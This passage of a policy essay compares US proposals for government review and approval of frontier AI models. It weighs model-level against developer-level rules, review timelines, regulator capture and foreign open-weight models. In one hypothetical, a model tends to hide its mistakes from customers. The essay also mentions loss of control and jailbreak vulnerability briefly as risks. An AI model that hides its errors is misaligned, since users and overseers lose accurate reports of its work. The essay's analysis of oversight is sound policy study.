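| *Certified Safe* | Full review of the plan | Main object of the review | Inspections of sites | Training and release |
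| OpenAI | None | Government tests before public release, with safeguards | Annual audits and periodic outside assessments | None |
| ARI | No separate approval | Government tests during development and use | Main object of the review | Emergency orders, subject to a court |
| Amodei | Risk assessment when training starts | Tests by government or licensed outsiders | Permanent outside evaluators | Training, internal use and release |

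The proposals also differ on state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, while ARI and Amodei would let states require more. Khan warns that Congress could override working laws such as California's years before the federal tests exist.

### The case for rules on the model

A rule that applies to the model can save a lot of repeated work. Suppose Model M tends to hide its mistakes, and 300 hospitals buy the triage tool and 5,000 companies buy the coding agent. Few customers could detect this tendency, and most could not train it away. If a reviewer finds it before release, the developer can correct the model for all of them.

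The main alternative is to regulate each use. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to services or jobs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the bill might have covered an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

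Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief could steal a model before anyone has built a product on it, and that regulators of particular products rarely have enough access to judge the underlying model. If a model had to be approved before deployment, a hospital using it for triage would still have to test the triage tool with its own staff, but it would not have to investigate whether the model can attack computer networks.

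### The case for rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that rules on use are a poor way to deal with the most severe risks, but they would rather regulate the company than the model. For example, they suggest a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

They first object that the computing power used in training no longer identifies the most capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Both models also performed better when given more time to reason, an improvement that a count of training operations does not measure.

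What counts toward a computing-power threshold is open to argument. A lawmaker would have to decide whether to include computing power used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If an AI model above the threshold invents a more efficient architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold, the lawmaker would have to decide whether the rule covers the new model. A company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold, and officials would spend their time checking its calculations.

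Rules that apply only to models with dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but they would reward developers for not looking for such abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no test of a single model would find. A spy might steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer may have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

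This is a strong case for using company size to decide whom the law covers, since company budgets are easier to measure than model abilities, but it is a weaker case against testing models. A small laboratory with an efficient method could spend $200 million on a dangerous model and stay well below $1 billion. Supervising the developer is also of little use once the model's weights are public. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements could concern a model's properties if they are part of wider supervision of the developer.

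A law could therefore select companies by their spending and computing power, require continuous inspections of them, and make each major release depend on tests of the model. ARI's plan comes close to this but does not include a routine approval decision before release.

### Whether there is a standard to certify against

American rules for rocket launches limit expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch. Regulators can apply such a figure because engineers have decades of data on explosions and falling debris. No comparable data exist for frontier models. Khan notes that two of the four dangers at the centre of OpenAI's plan, loss of control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measure. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and by June 2026 officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

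Supporters of approval can answer that aviation regulators deal with new technology through special conditions, which they make more exact as they learn. *Certified Safe* recommends starting with broad principles for the same reason. But broad principles give the regulator wide discretion in the early years, when it has the least experience.

The objection is very strong against a certificate that declares a model safe, but much weaker against a power to refuse approval to models with specific faults, such as a chat app's vulnerability to common jailbreaks.

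### Whether enough people could do the reviews

The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a field where industry pays far more. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9% of all people with doctorates.

It replies that a regulator would deal with only a handful of developers, could charge them fees, and could bring in academics for particular projects. Khan likewise thinks that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. ARI would start with government testers because it sees no healthy market for private ones. Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a CAISI budget of about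 $100 million a year. That is ten times what the office receives now and would pay for a serious staff.

Money can't solve the whole problem quickly. The UK AI Security Institute needed five months to build its Zero Energy test, and two of OpenAI's models solved it. A regulator would need people to run the existing tests and to keep inventing harder ones.

### Whether large firms would capture the regulator

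In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan could lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Le Pogam argues that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would keep competitors out.

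An exemption for small companies only partly answers this objection, because a start-up would face the full cost of review as soon as it trained its first frontier model. *Certified Safe* proposes subsidies for new entrants and regards the problem as fairly easy to solve. That seems reasonable, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford a review.

Khan warns that developers could influence how CAISI judges their models, even if Congress writes a neutral law. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers, using data they supply, and whoever defines a measure of dangerous progress largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also need to hire from the companies it tests, and its staff might hope to return to them.

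ARI's plan has some protections against this. The government alone sets the standards, examiners rotate between companies, and staff face limits on moving between jobs at an examiner and a developer. If private testers eventually take part, developers would pay them through a government fund, and no tester could depend too heavily on one customer. These rules would help, but the FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that a regulator also needs enough technical knowledge to notice when a company leaves something out.

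### How long a review can take

A full British reactor assessment is expected to take about 48 months. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for early government access to a model. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon. If the first came out on 15 October, the average gap between releases was about 11 days.

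Suppose each model had needed approval, and that Google had submitted each one on the day it actually released it.

| | 48-month assessment | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the average gap | About 130 times as long | About 2.6 times as long |
| Neon's release if separate teams review the models at the same time | November 2030 | 18 December 2026 |
| Neon's release if one team reviews them in turn | October 2042 | 12 February 2027 |

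Assessing a frontier AI model for as long as a nuclear reactor is impossible. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A 48-month assessment could have lasted through that entire change. The comparison is a little unfair to reactor regulators, because a new reactor should run for about 60 years, more than ten times as long as its assessment.

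A 30-day review is feasible, but only with enough staff. Neon would have been a month late with separate teams and 86 days late with one team, mostly because it would have had to wait for the other three. The number of reviewers can therefore matter as much as the length of each review.

Google's autumn was also unusually busy. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, and a 30-day review would take about a fifth of the time between them. A regulator could also shorten the review for a model that differs little from an approved one, as the European Code does.

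Delay makes programmers and patients wait longer for better tools, along with people who would use a new model to find and repair flaws in software. *Certified Safe* proposes reducing the delay by planning the tests while the model is still training. It also reports that the FDA cut its median review time for a new drug from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved more drugs. But 11 months would still be far too long for a frontier model.

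Compulsory review has an advantage over voluntary delay because if all the leading American developers have to wait 30 days, their order stays the same. A company that waits alone can lose its place to a competitor. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run "very substantial", because these developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Foreign models with open weights

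An American regulator could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, and Americans could download them within hours. Khan observes that OpenAI's plan for incident reporting has a similar gap, because it cannot cover downloaded models.

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months. A 30-day review would take up between a sixth and a quarter of that four-to-six-month gap. If the regulator refused a dangerous American model, people could probably download something comparable within six months.

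Companies could still use those months to repair the software flaws that the American model had found, before criminals had a similar tool. A refusal would be much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix in six months. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation. This would protect government offices and give foreign developers a reason to submit their models, but it would do nothing about private misuse.

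A long review would have the opposite of its intended effect. If approval took 11 months, Americans could download a foreign model with similar abilities and no filters well before they could use the approved one.

### False assurance

In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory approved a new liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people. A government certificate based on the wrong tests could do more damage than a company's own approval, because more people would trust it.

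A certificate could make things worse if customers relied on it instead of their own checks. Suppose ten of every 100 models have a serious fault, and customers' own checks catch six of the ten. A regulator then starts certifying models and catches five. If customers trust the certificate and stop checking, five faulty models get through instead of four. If customers keep checking, and their checks catch the same share of the remaining faults, only two get through.

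The benefit of approval therefore depends on keeping the other checks in place. ARI would give a developer no legal immunity for passing an examination, and OpenAI and Amodei also want developers to remain liable for harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a certified company a reason to keep looking for faults. Khan points out that this threat works less well for the worst outcomes, because compensation cannot undo a catastrophe and the damages might be more than the company could pay.
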